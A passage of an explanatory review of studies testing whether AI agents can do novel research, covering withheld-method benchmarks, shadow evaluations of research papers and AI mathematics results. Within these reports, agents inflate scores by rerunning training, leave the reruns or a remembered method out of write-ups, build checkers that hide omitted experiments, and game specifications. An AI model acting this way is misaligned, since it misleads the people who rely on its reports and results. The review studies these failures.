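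Code for running a model can in principle be tested, so if agents succeeded wherever a test exists, we would expect the opposite order. But the two kinds of work may differ in length, and testing speed may require scarce hardware. An experienced engineer may also care about requirements that no test covers, as the open-source maintainers did when they rejected patches that had passed the tests.

### Why checking explains more than precedent

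No experiment has varied all four conditions separately, so the best available option is to compare tasks that happen to combine them differently. The classifications below are approximate.

| Task | Precedent | Cheap check | Clear goal | Cheap trials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | Plenty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Finished, with flaws |
| Unseen ARC-AGI-3 games | Format only | Yes | Not stated | Mostly | Scores up to 99.9% |
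| Greenblatt's AI research task | Known ideas mostly used up | Yes | Yes | Partly | Days of progress instead of months |
| Remote Labor Index projects | Plenty | No | Partly | Mostly | 16.1% acceptable in July 2026 |
| Designing an AI evaluation | Plenty | No | Partly | Mostly | Near or below METR's minimum standard |
| Scoring philosophical arguments | Plenty | No | Partly | Yes | Worse than people |

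The C compiler and the last three tasks all had plenty of precedent, but agents did well only on the compiler, where they could check their work. The games had little precedent beyond their format, but the best agents still mastered them because each move gave an immediate result. Whether agents can easily check their work therefore predicts success better than precedent does.

This supports the checking explanation only moderately, because the tasks without an easy check also had vaguer goals. Part of the problem may be that nobody had told the agent exactly what counts as good work. METR's earlier messiness analysis doesn't resolve this, because even its messier tasks had automatic scoring. It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from checks the agent runs during the attempt and how much from graded practice in training. Greenblatt's comparison of three groups of tasks suggests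 that checks during the attempt matter more, but it is based on impression rather than measurement.

The evidence on whether tasks are harder when mistakes have greater consequences is weaker still. It consists mainly of the modest difference METR found on such tasks and the ease with which agents learned games that let them undo a move. A fair test would give agents the same task twice, once on a copy they can reset and once on a system where every mistake is permanent.

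All these results are consistent with the claim that agents struggle when a task needs an idea nobody has published. So far, the only direct support for that claim is Greenblatt's research task, where agents could easily check their work but still ran short of ideas. The broader claim, that agents fail because nobody has done the task before, doesn't fit the games or the freelance projects.

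## Can agents invent a method when the known one is withheld?

Greenblatt's agents ran short of ideas on a single problem that experts had already worked over. Other researchers have created the same difficulty on purpose. They take a paper that introduced a better method, remove that method, and keep the data, the scoring program and the older methods it improved on. An agent then has to beat the older methods without knowing the new one. The paper's result shows how large an improvement was possible.

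### Scoring a rediscovery

Let *b* be the score of the best older method (the baseline), *p* the score of the paper's method and *a* the agent's score. The share of the human gain that the agent recovered is

$$R = \frac{a-b}{p-b}$$

An agent that matches the baseline scores *R* = 0%, and one that matches the paper scores 100%. *R* is negative if the agent does worse than the baseline and exceeds 100% if it does better than the paper.

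Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, built five tasks this way from papers that leading AI conferences had singled out in 2025. One task is about finding pictures that match a text, and texts that match a picture. Given a text, the best older method ranks the right picture first 69.9% of the time, and the paper's method does so 70.3% of the time. An agent running GPT-5 reached 70.0% in the best of three tries, so

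$$R = \frac{70.0-69.9}{70.3-69.9} = 25\%$$

In the other direction, from picture to text, the older method scored 60.65%, the paper's method 63.35% and the agent 58.95%, so *R* is −63%. Luck has a large effect on *R* when the human gain is small. The human gain behind the first figure was only 0.4 points, so another tenth of a point for the agent would have raised *R* from 25% to 50%.

ResearchGym reports a simpler ratio, *a*/*p*. By that measure, the agent reached 96% on this task, but the older method, whose code the agent had from the start, gets 98%.

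ResearchGym withholds the known method but leaves the rest of the preparation in place. The software is already installed, the data are ready, and the agent can run the scoring program at any time. The agent is also given a question already known to have a good answer, which the original researchers couldn't be sure of when they began. Garikaparthi and colleagues started with 1,387 papers and kept five, after ruling out those without objective scoring or with experiments too large for one graphics chip (GPU).

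Withholding a paper's method removes only part of the precedent, because the agent's model was presumably trained on much of the earlier work behind that method. The model must not have been trained on the paper itself, so Garikaparthi and colleagues chose papers that probably came out after the models' training data ended. They limited web search to pages from before October 2024 and blocked 160 web addresses connected with the papers. They also put each removed method back into its task to confirm that it still produced roughly the published score.

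### Agents with the right idea

GPT-5 attempted each ResearchGym task three times, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per attempt. It beat the baseline in 1 of 15 attempts. The task in that attempt was to explain the predictions a model makes from data recorded over time. GPT-5 scored 31% above the baseline on one measure, which was better than the paper's own method, and 8% below the baseline on the other. ResearchGym averages these into an improvement of 11.5%.

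An agent could have matched the baseline by submitting the older method unchanged, so a lack of ideas alone can't explain the other 14 attempts. Garikaparthi and colleagues tested whether ideas were the problem by giving the agent a short description of the paper's main idea, without code or settings. If finding the idea were the main obstacle, this hint should have helped a lot.

The hint helped on one task, about processing text on materials science, where the agent reached 83% of the paper's score with it and 49% without it, though even the higher score was below the baseline. On a task about learning new categories without forgetting old ones, accuracy was 78.5% with the hint and 80.4% in the best attempt without it, while the baseline scored 86.75%.

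GPT-5 evidently had as much trouble carrying out an idea as finding one. The clearest failure was in reinforcement learning, where the paper's idea was to train a second model to generate useful practice data for the first. GPT-5 described this idea correctly in its plan, but its generator never produced any data, and its final score was 71, compared with the paper's 4,102.

Its ideas also varied little between runs. Garikaparthi and colleagues looked at more than 20 runs on the task about learning without forgetting. The agents gave their methods different names, but every one combined a small trainable addition to the network with a penalty for changing whatever mattered to earlier tasks. A company that runs such an agent 20 times may therefore get only one idea, though each run is another chance of a clean implementation.

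GPT-5 is now an old model. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 had similar trouble and are not much newer. The results are still useful, mainly because the hint separates having an idea from making it work.

### Epoch AI's test of a newer paper

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test that Epoch AI ran on stronger models with much more computing power. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours, and no internet access, to develop a new way of training a language model after its initial training. Epoch compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from a paper neither model had seen.

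When a language model learns to program by reinforcement learning, it usually gets a single number for each attempt, such as 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't. That number doesn't show which part of a long answer was wrong, but the error message from a failed program often does. SDPO, the method introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), turns such messages into detailed feedback on the model's answer. It doesn't need a stronger model as a teacher, because the model being trained learns from its own reading of the message.

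Neither agent found a method comparable to SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol recovered 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method slowed training considerably, and part of the improvement came from a practice that Epoch ruled out of scope. When Epoch compared scores at similar training times and excluded that part, the figure fell to 15%. Even that 15% seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all.

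Epoch excluded the practice of rerunning nearly identical training runs. Training involves chance, so the best of many runs looks better than a typical one even when the method has no effect. The records show that both agents knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

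Both write-ups also described the new mechanisms at length and hardly acknowledged the existing work behind them. A manager who read only the write-up would have thought the agent had invented something useful. Owen and Bye had to go through the agents' reasoning and results to find out otherwise, which uses up some of the time an automated researcher is supposed to save.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, came out before Epoch finished. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of remembering it. Astra got the highest score in the test, but did so by rebuilding part of SDPO. It searched the code it had been given for the term "SDPO" but didn't mention the method in its write-up. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO and stopped after several disappointing experiments.

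These two runs can't show whether the models would have thought of the idea themselves. Astra may have succeeded from memory, and Fable 5.1 already had the idea, so lacking it could hardly explain the failure. The runs do show that knowing the method wasn't enough, since neither model matched the original paper's score. Fable 5 didn't match it either when Epoch gave it the paper's text. GPT-5 had the same difficulty when given ResearchGym's hints, and the problem of carrying out research ideas persists in newer models.

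A withheld-method test therefore stays valid only briefly. The paper has to be newer than the model's training data, but while evaluators are turning it into a task, companies release new models that may have been trained on it. Epoch has also used only one paper so far. Some methods are surely easier to rediscover than SDPO, and the 15% result is weak evidence of how an agent would do on them.

### Showing agents the best known method

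Another way to keep memory from helping is to give the agent strong known methods at the start. In *MLS-Bench*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the agent complete code for at least three human methods, including the strongest they could reproduce, and ask it for a better one. Remembering a published method will probably not help the agent, because it already has the best one.

The benchmark has 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning, from language models to robotics. In each task, the agent may change one component, such as the formula a model minimises in training. It can't edit the scoring program, enlarge the model beyond a limit or train for longer than the human methods did. These rules prevent most ways of raising a score without improving the method.

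For a measure with no natural upper limit, the score depends on the worst supplied method *w* and the best one *b*:

$$S = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\ln 3\cdot\frac{a-w}{b-w}\right) - 1$$

Here *σ* is the same S-shaped function as in the time-horizon formula. An agent that matches the worst method scores 0, and one that matches the best scores 0.5. An agent that beats the best method by as much as that method beats the worst scores 0.8. Each task tests the agent's method in at least three settings, such as different data or larger models, and combines the results with a geometric mean. A method that works in one setting and fails in another therefore scores poorly.

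Lyu and colleagues ran five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on all the tasks, and ten more on a selection of 30. No agent came close to reliably matching the human methods. The agents were better at tuning the settings of a method they already had than at producing a new one that worked in several contexts. Extra attempts, computing power and background information didn't remove the difficulty. Lyu and colleagues attribute it partly to weak scientific judgment, because the agents planned their experiments badly and drew poor conclusions from the results.

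MLS-Bench is in one respect harsher than ResearchGym, which withholds a known method. ResearchGym's tasks come from papers that found an improvement, so an improvement is certainly possible. On some MLS-Bench tasks, the best known method may be hard for anyone to beat within the rules, so an agent's failure doesn't show that a human researcher would have succeeded.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, gave agents deliberately poor solutions to improve, rather than withholding a paper's method. Each of the 36 tasks starts with a solution that works, such as a slow program, and gives the agent 2 to 12 hours to make it better. The score compares the result with the starting point and with an expert's solution. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, tried every task three times.

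The agents often made large improvements. Opus 4.7 did best, with an average score of 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The weakest model was 0.24 behind the strongest on average, but only 0.12 behind when Li and colleagues counted each model's best of three tries. So the weaker models could often find a good solution, but were less likely to do so in a single attempt.

Li and colleagues took each model's best solution to each task, 252 in all, and had Claude Opus 4.8 sort them into eight categories based on the code changes and the agent's notes. The largest share, 44%, combined several known techniques. The researchers then reviewed every solution Opus 4.8 had labelled a new approach and kept the label for three.

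Most of these tasks had plenty of known techniques, and combining them was a sensible way to get a high score. The study therefore shows only what agents do when combining known techniques is enough.

### Better results, mostly from known ingredients

Agents have done better where they could test many ideas quickly against a clear score. Anthropic first used agents as alignment researchers on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model with help from a weaker one. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended the approach to ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in AI models, such as deceiving or flattering users.

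Their agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes, measured how much the behaviour had decreased, and then tried again. There was no withheld method to compare with, so Chen and colleagues scored the agents with a version of *R* that uses a perfect score in place of the paper's. They also had 28 experienced researchers spend up to eight hours each on methods for the same benchmarks. The best agent methods beat the human ones and also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

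The comparison somewhat favours the agents because Chen and colleagues picked the strongest of the agents' methods, and eight hours is a short time for a person to develop a training method. But the tests on new benchmarks and larger models make it unlikely that the agents had merely exploited quirks of the score.

The benchmarks measured how well the methods worked but not whether they were new. Since the agents began by searching the literature, many of their methods were probably adaptations of published ones. Starting the agents from the human researchers' ideas didn't improve their results, so a shortage of good starting ideas doesn't seem to have held them back on this kind of problem.

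The AI company Prime Intellect had agents work on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. In its earlier experiments, agents had struggled to find new ideas, perhaps because they paid too much attention to changes that other people had already proposed online. This time, Prime Intellect cut off their internet access. It found that models such as Claude Fable 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol differed greatly in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. Prime Intellect judged that no run produced a fundamentally new method and that everything in the winning solutions resembled something in the literature. Even without the internet, the agents could still draw on their memory of published work.

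Claude Fable has a better claim to originality in the CIFAR speedrun, a contest to train a program as fast as possible to recognise small photographs. According to *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Fable improved on the leading solution, by the company Hiverge. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't, so they improved an older record instead. Most of their gains came from shortening the training schedule, from 10.5 passes through the photographs to between 9 and 9.75. Because such changes adjust a method without adding an idea, the post calls them "shallow", a term from METR's classification of advances in a similar contest.

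Fable's changes went further, but several are familiar kinds of engineering work, such as merging steps so that the graphics chip wastes less time. The post describes them as innovations compared with the solution Fable started from, but a specialist might know of earlier uses. The post also reports specification gaming, which means satisfying the wording of a task while defeating its purpose, so a fast time in this contest needs checking before anyone counts it as an advance.

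### Planning without programming

Poor execution spoiled many of these attempts, so it would help to test planning separately. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) does this by having the model under test decide which experiments to run and interpret the results, while a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. The 24 human experts had the same assistant and the same limit of 40 GPU-hours. Jaffe and Sherburn also paid the experts to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting.

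The eight tasks are unpublished problems from AI research, such as choosing data for training a language model. No solutions to them exist online, and copying a method from a similar problem doesn't work well. Claude Opus 5.5 was the best of 20 models. It matched the best human attempt's score with less than half the computing time, but with only eight tasks the margin of error is wide (the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of human to model computing time is 1.15 to 4.37). It also cost about a thirtieth as much per run.

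Models were still worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from luck. In the strongest human runs, experts first measured how much results varied when nothing had changed, then ignored any gain smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real. Epoch's agents knowingly exploited the same weakness in their evidence.

Jaffe and Sherburn also used Claude Fable 5.0, with web access, to classify the originality of 540 submissions by 18 models and of the experts' submissions.

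| Label | Meaning | Human experts' submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned | It follows an existing recipe and adjusts the settings. | 20% |
| Composed | It combines published components in a way nobody has published. | 72% |
| Modified | It changes the structure of at least one published component. | 8% |
| Invented | At least one structural component doesn't exist in the literature. | 0% |

None of the models' 540 submissions counted as Invented either, nor did any of roughly 1,600 other experiments, including failed and rejected ones, from the most successful runs. Composed submissions were the most common kind in the better runs, as among the experts. Modified submissions were rare until GPT-5.6 Sol, making up at most 1 in 30 for any earlier model.

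By this standard, the best agents are about as original as experts who work on the same problem for a few days. Neither group produced a truly inventive submission, but the evidence is weaker for the experts because they made only about two dozen submissions. If one submission in a hundred were truly inventive, two dozen would include none nearly 80% of the time. With 540 independent submissions, the chance of finding none would be below 1%.

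### Would human research pass?

The verdict on novelty depends on who gives it and how strict they are.

| Test | Who judged novelty | Verdict on the agents' work |
|---|---|---|
| ResearchGym | The researchers compared the main ideas across runs. | Variations on one approach within each task |
| Epoch AI's test | Epoch reviewed the agents' reasoning and results. | Sol's small gain came from earlier methods |
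| MLS-Bench | Human experts assessed the methods. | New mechanisms were rare and often weakly justified |
| Li and colleagues' 36 tasks | Opus 4.8 sorted the solutions, and the researchers reviewed those it called new. | 3 of 252 were new approaches |
| TasteVal | Fable 5.0 labelled the submissions after searching the web. | 0 of 540 were Invented |
| Prime Intellect's optimiser runs | Prime Intellect judged its own experiment. | No fundamentally new method |
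| CIFAR speedrun | The post compared the changes with earlier record solutions. | Fable added ideas, and older models mostly tuned |

A language model acting as judge may wrongly call an idea new because it missed an obscure paper, or wrongly call it old because it loosely resembles something published. In the study by Li and colleagues, people reviewed only the solutions that Opus 4.8 had called new. That would catch ideas wrongly called new but not ideas wrongly called old, so the count of three may be too low. Still, people and models reached similar verdicts in most of these tests, so the judges are unlikely to have overlooked many inventions.

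ResearchGym's own source papers suggest that much published human research would fail under the same rules. Garikaparthi and colleagues criticise the agents because four of their five methods for explaining predictions were variants of a known technique called integrated gradients. The paper they withheld for that task, *TIMING: Temporality-Aware Integrated Gradients for Time Series Explanation*, also presents a variant of integrated gradients, judging by its title. The agents' methods for learning without forgetting all relied on a technique called low-rank adaptation, as does the paper withheld for that task. Conferences had named both withheld papers among the year's best.

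SDPO would also be a borderline case. It combines reinforcement learning with distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers, and both methods are much older than the paper. A strict judge might label the combination Modified rather than Invented.

Most research recombines and adapts existing methods. Human researchers don't routinely invent new ones, so it would be unfair to fault the agents for not doing so. The researchers who wrote the papers differed from the agents mainly in finding an adaptation that worked, and *R* measures that without anyone having to decide whether the idea was new. The agents still had a poor *R* on SDPO, where Epoch had explicitly asked for a new technique and supplied plenty of computing power.

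The rare human inventions matter more than their number suggests, because other researchers spend years recombining them. None of these tests could easily detect an agent that produces one such idea in ten thousand attempts, and studying a few dozen human experts for days can't show how often people produce one. In mathematics, a proof of an open conjecture is a different kind of evidence because it can't have been copied from an earlier proof, though its ideas may still be old.

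For most companies, an agent that recombines known techniques well is enough. Chen and colleagues' agents reduced deception in a model, whether or not their methods count as inventions. Originality matters once the known techniques are used up, and then it is also harder to tell from a good score whether the agent found something or only had lucky training runs.

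## Can agents do research when nothing scores their progress?

Agents that looked for a withheld method could run a program to check whether each version was better than the last. Researchers often have no such program. They have to decide which experiment would answer a question, whether a result is convincing and when to abandon an approach. They may not learn whether they chose well until other experts read the paper.

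Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on this kind of work. They had an agent try to answer the central question of each of two unpublished papers, then asked the papers' authors to review the results. They call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the researchers without seeing their paper. The findings weren't public, which rules out contamination.

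### Two questions and six days

Both papers were submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. The Personas paper asks whether researchers can treat a language model's personality as a set of coordinates. They would change a trait, such as how formal the model is, by adjusting its weights (the internal numbers set during training), and they would be able to predict the effect of combining several such adjustments. The agent had to produce a method, evidence on whether the traits were independent, and a test on a behaviour it hadn't trained directly.

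The TabPFN paper is about models that make predictions from tables, such as patient records. These models can lose accuracy when new records differ from the examples they were given, and users may not notice because the correct answers arrive late or never. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops but not when the data change harmlessly. It also had to explain why the alarm suits these models better than older kinds.

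The questions contained no hints about promising approaches. Each agent had $3,000 to spend on model use, further credit for graphics chips, its own computer and full access to the web. Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general harness that works with models from different companies. For feedback, they had three outside AI reviewing tools and a subagent (a helper the main agent starts) that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. The agents had an environment, tools and plenty of background reading, but no reliable grader and no answer to copy.

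The team intervened three times. It repaired a fault in the harness and asked for a more readable rewrite of each paper. It also extended the deadline from five days to six, because the agents had submitted drafts that their own reviewer rated "Weak Reject".

### Working experiments, rejected papers

The authors rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
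| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |

Engineering errors didn't stop the agents, which surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost everything that broke. The TabPFN agent, for example, worked out that four rented machines kept crashing because a system folder was missing. Most of the twelve collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed before the runs had expected an agent to get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve.

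The authors also liked some of the agents' work. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas, and David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who reviewed the Personas paper, found one of its results interesting. Earlier research had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. The agent found that training on only the style of such answers didn't have this effect.

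### Where the research went wrong

The team spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs and identified five patterns of failure, according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by team members in AI as Normal Technology.

One was poor judgment about what counts as good evidence. The Personas agent picked five traits by hand and measured them mainly by counting words from a list it had made for each trait. If someone trains a model on formal text and then counts formal words, a higher count shows little about whether the model's personality has changed. Africa called the measure "weak and potentially circular".

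The agents also failed to backtrack. The TabPFN agent tried six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it settled on a paper arguing that a model's internal signals offer no advantage for this kind of alarm. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who reviewed the paper, agreed from experience that the signals the agent tried don't work, but called the general conclusion "a huge leap". The instructions may have contributed, because they required a paper and didn't let the agent report failure.

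A third pattern was that the agents didn't respond creatively to criticism. The TabPFN agent's own reviewer pointed out, much as Nguyen later did, that six failed signals don't prove that no signal would work. Both agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats, rather than redesigning their experiments or looking for another way to approach the question. Their self-reviews never recommended acceptance, but that doesn't prove the AI reviewer was a good judge, because a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts.

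The agents also used their time and money poorly. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five, when the first of its three methods gave some basic positive results. Both agents spent less than half of their model budget. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer rejected the paper again.

Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. Each agent had a paid credit for the best outside reviewing tool, but only one used it.

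Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. The agents dropped attractive claims when the data didn't support them. Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught every case.

### Would a better harness have helped?

On ARC-AGI-3, a harness that discarded the model's reasoning severely lowered scores, so a fault in OpenClaw could have spoiled these runs too. OpenClaw did conflict with the way Anthropic signs its models' reasoning, which crashed the session 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the Personas run. With each restart, the agent lost some of what it had in memory. The run with more crashes got the lower score, but both papers were clear rejections with similar weaknesses.

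The team had tried to improve the harness before the main runs. It ran two pilots with the model's reasoning switched off, which produced worse papers, and then asked Claude Fable 5 to change the harness to prevent the same failures. Like the agents, Fable 5 drew conclusions from too little evidence, making broad changes based on a single run. It also swapped rules without addressing the main problems.

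A rerun of the TabPFN question is more informative. This time the model was GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness at the "ultra" setting, which has several agents work together. If the agent stopped early, another copy of the model reviewed the paper and the harness sent the agent back to work.

The rerun again had experiments that were too small, badly formatted figures and no new contribution. Sol had the opposite problem with its budget, using up the $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It had already spent most of the money when it began testing its best candidate on a larger scale. Sol did improve on Opus 4.8 in one respect, by finding and using a dataset in which the change was real, where Opus 4.8 had relied almost entirely on artificial changes to its data. Kirgis and colleagues don't report a score from the original authors for this run.

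The rerun makes it unlikely that OpenClaw alone caused the TabPFN failure. A harness designed for research might still help, since a program can easily release a budget in stages or refuse a ten-page paper. It would be harder to make an agent start over when its reviewer finds a fatal flaw. These agents had the criticism and could have started a subagent with no memory of the failed approaches, but they rarely did.

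### Reviewers who had already answered the question

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had spent months on their own answers, and coauthored the evaluation. Africa said in a side comment that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", though he said he wouldn't put that in a real review. He was evidently comparing the agent's paper with his own approach.

Still, a stranger could have found most of the faults. The subagent that reviewed the Personas paper hadn't seen the original research, and it also objected to the hand-picked traits and the word lists. Nguyen praised the TabPFN paper's honesty about its limitations while giving it the lowest possible score. Bias may have affected the scores somewhat, but it probably doesn't explain two clear rejections.

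The lack of a human comparison is a bigger weakness. The original researchers took much longer than six days and used far more computing time, and nobody asked other researchers to attempt the questions within the agents' limits. Experts might also reject a paper that a good researcher wrote in six days. A fairer test would mix papers written by people under those limits with the agents' papers, and have experts review them without knowing who wrote each one.

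Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. That view could have influenced which questions they chose and which failures they noticed. To limit the effect, they worked with people who disagreed and recorded predictions in advance. The median collaborator gave the agents a 30% chance of at least a weak accept. The team also released logs and reviews, but withheld the TabPFN agent's paper and detailed logs because the original research was still unpublished in August. Outsiders could therefore fully check only one of the two main runs.

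The coauthors disagree about why the agents failed. Some think the agents lacked creativity, while others think they became locked into early conclusions and couldn't use feedback. If the agents were locked in, giving the problem to a fresh copy that hasn't seen the failed attempts might solve this, but if they lacked creativity, a fresh copy would probably fail in the same way.

Two rejections also leave open the possibility that agents would succeed on a fair share of other questions.

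### Fifteen more research questions

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) was a larger test with newer models. Ten scientists, most of them with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. As far as the scientists knew, nobody had published these follow-ups. The agents had no time limit and received the original paper, its code and data, and a full list of the conditions that the paper they wrote had to meet.

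Nine agents wrote 135 papers, and none met every condition. The table shows the three agents that did best, along with Claude Fable 5 and the model from the main shadow evaluations.

| Agent | Papers that passed every integrity check | Papers that met at least 90% of the scientist's success conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
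| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The overall result of zero understates how well the agents did, because one missing item was enough to fail a paper. Required files or records, such as a dated plan written before the experiments, were inadequate for 128 papers. But 83 papers also missed the scientific targets, some of which may have been impossible to meet, since nobody had carried out these studies before.

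GPT-6 Astra graded the papers and also got the highest scores. It applied conditions that the scientists had reviewed and edited, but unlike the authors in the shadow evaluations, the scientists didn't grade the papers themselves.

Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 attempts and found that agents backtracked too little in 34. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that its method had missed a target and had done worse on all three new materials, but wrote the paper anyway. In 58 of the attempts, agents checked their own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, left four planned experiments out of its schedule and then built a completion checker from that same schedule, so the checker couldn't detect the omission and reported that all 41 runs were complete.

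All 15 papers by Claude Opus 4.8 failed Lee and colleagues' integrity check, but Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating by the same model. This may be partly because Lee and colleagues also counted mismatches between a paper and its code, which can result from carelessness, and because the OpenClaw agents were explicitly told to double-check their subagents.

### Four earlier attempts

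Engineering was a bigger obstacle for older models. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to turn a machine-learning idea into a finished paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro did the planning, and Claude Code, running two Claude models from 2025, did the programming and writing.

Three attempts failed. In the first, which used the card game Hanabi, the agent kept going back to an outdated version of the game's software even after instructions to use another. In the second, training ran too slowly, so Claude Code replaced the planning method it was supposed to study with a simpler one. The test was also so easy that both the new method and the one it was meant to beat got near-perfect results. In the third, the standard method the agent rebuilt for comparison performed 95% below its published level, partly because the code gave it zeros instead of real rewards.

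The fourth attempt was about detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers. The detector was based on the idea that a model under attack would answer inconsistently. When it failed, the agents changed the topic to why, and found that well-trained models refuse in nearly identical words, which the detector classified as normal behaviour. Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted the paper and 47 others from 254 submissions. Three AI reviewers and one human reviewed the paper, and the human rated it a borderline accept.

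People had helped by choosing an idea that looked feasible, catching faulty output that the agents had missed and toning down the claims. The accepted paper and the rejected TabPFN paper both reported negative results, but the accepted paper explained why one method fails, while the TabPFN paper drew a general conclusion from a few failures.

By July 2026, agents could handle the kind of engineering that had caused three of these attempts to fail, but their experiments were still often too weak to answer the question.

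### What blind review tests

In blind review, the reviewers don't know who wrote a paper, so they can't mark it down because an AI did. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes a blind review of papers by The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI. Its developers submitted three papers the system had written to a workshop at ICLR 2025, another leading AI conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions were AI-generated but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, and the organisers said they would very likely have accepted it if the developers hadn't withdrawn it as planned.

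According to Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist*, the other two papers fell short, and none came close to the main conference's standard. The Decoder reported that people chose the most promising papers to submit, and that workshops typically accept 60 to 70% of submissions, compared with 20 to 30% at main conferences.

AI systems have since contributed to papers at main conferences, but with more human help. ACL, a leading conference on language technology, accepted a paper by a system called Zochi in 2025, after people had worked on the manuscript and the replies to reviewers. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes its system as a tool that human researchers used. The developers thoroughly checked and edited a paper it contributed to before the ALIFE 2026 conference accepted it.

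Readers also can't tell from an acceptance how many papers failed. A paper by The AI Scientist took about 15 hours and cost about $140 to produce, according to Scientific American. A developer could generate 20 for about $2,800, less than the $3,000 that each shadow agent had. If each paper had a 5% chance of acceptance, the formula for pass@k gives a 64% chance that at least one would be accepted.

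Luck plays a large part in peer review. NeurIPS has twice had two committees judge the same papers, and Kirgis and colleagues report that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun.

Reviewers usually have only a few hours for a paper and see little of the work behind it. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a study of The AI Scientist in which four of seven manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. Some reviewers also leave part of the work to AI. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports on an experiment at the ICML 2026 conference in which 22.5% of surveyed reviewers barred from using a language model said they had used one.

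Scores from AI reviewers are even weaker evidence. *ScientistTwo* (2026) reports an "acceptance rate" of 91.9%, but the reviewer was an AI system. Human experts wrote 282 reviews of 140 papers by another system, *FARS* (2026), and gave markedly lower ratings than an AI reviewer did.

Blind review and shadow evaluation also differ in who chooses the question. A system that writes papers for a conference can choose a topic it can handle and drop it if the experiments fail, as human researchers often do. In a shadow evaluation, the agent has to answer someone else's question, as an agent at a company usually would.

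## Do AI proofs of open mathematical problems count as unprepared work?

Open mathematical problems are also questions that someone else chose, and they have no known answer for an agent to copy. AI systems solved hundreds of them in 2026, including some famous ones. This is the strongest evidence that AI can succeed where no solution was known.

### Progress on 372 problems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost every result came from a single agent responding to a single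 prompt. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that an average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, which refute a general claim with a single case. Most of the others were general proofs.

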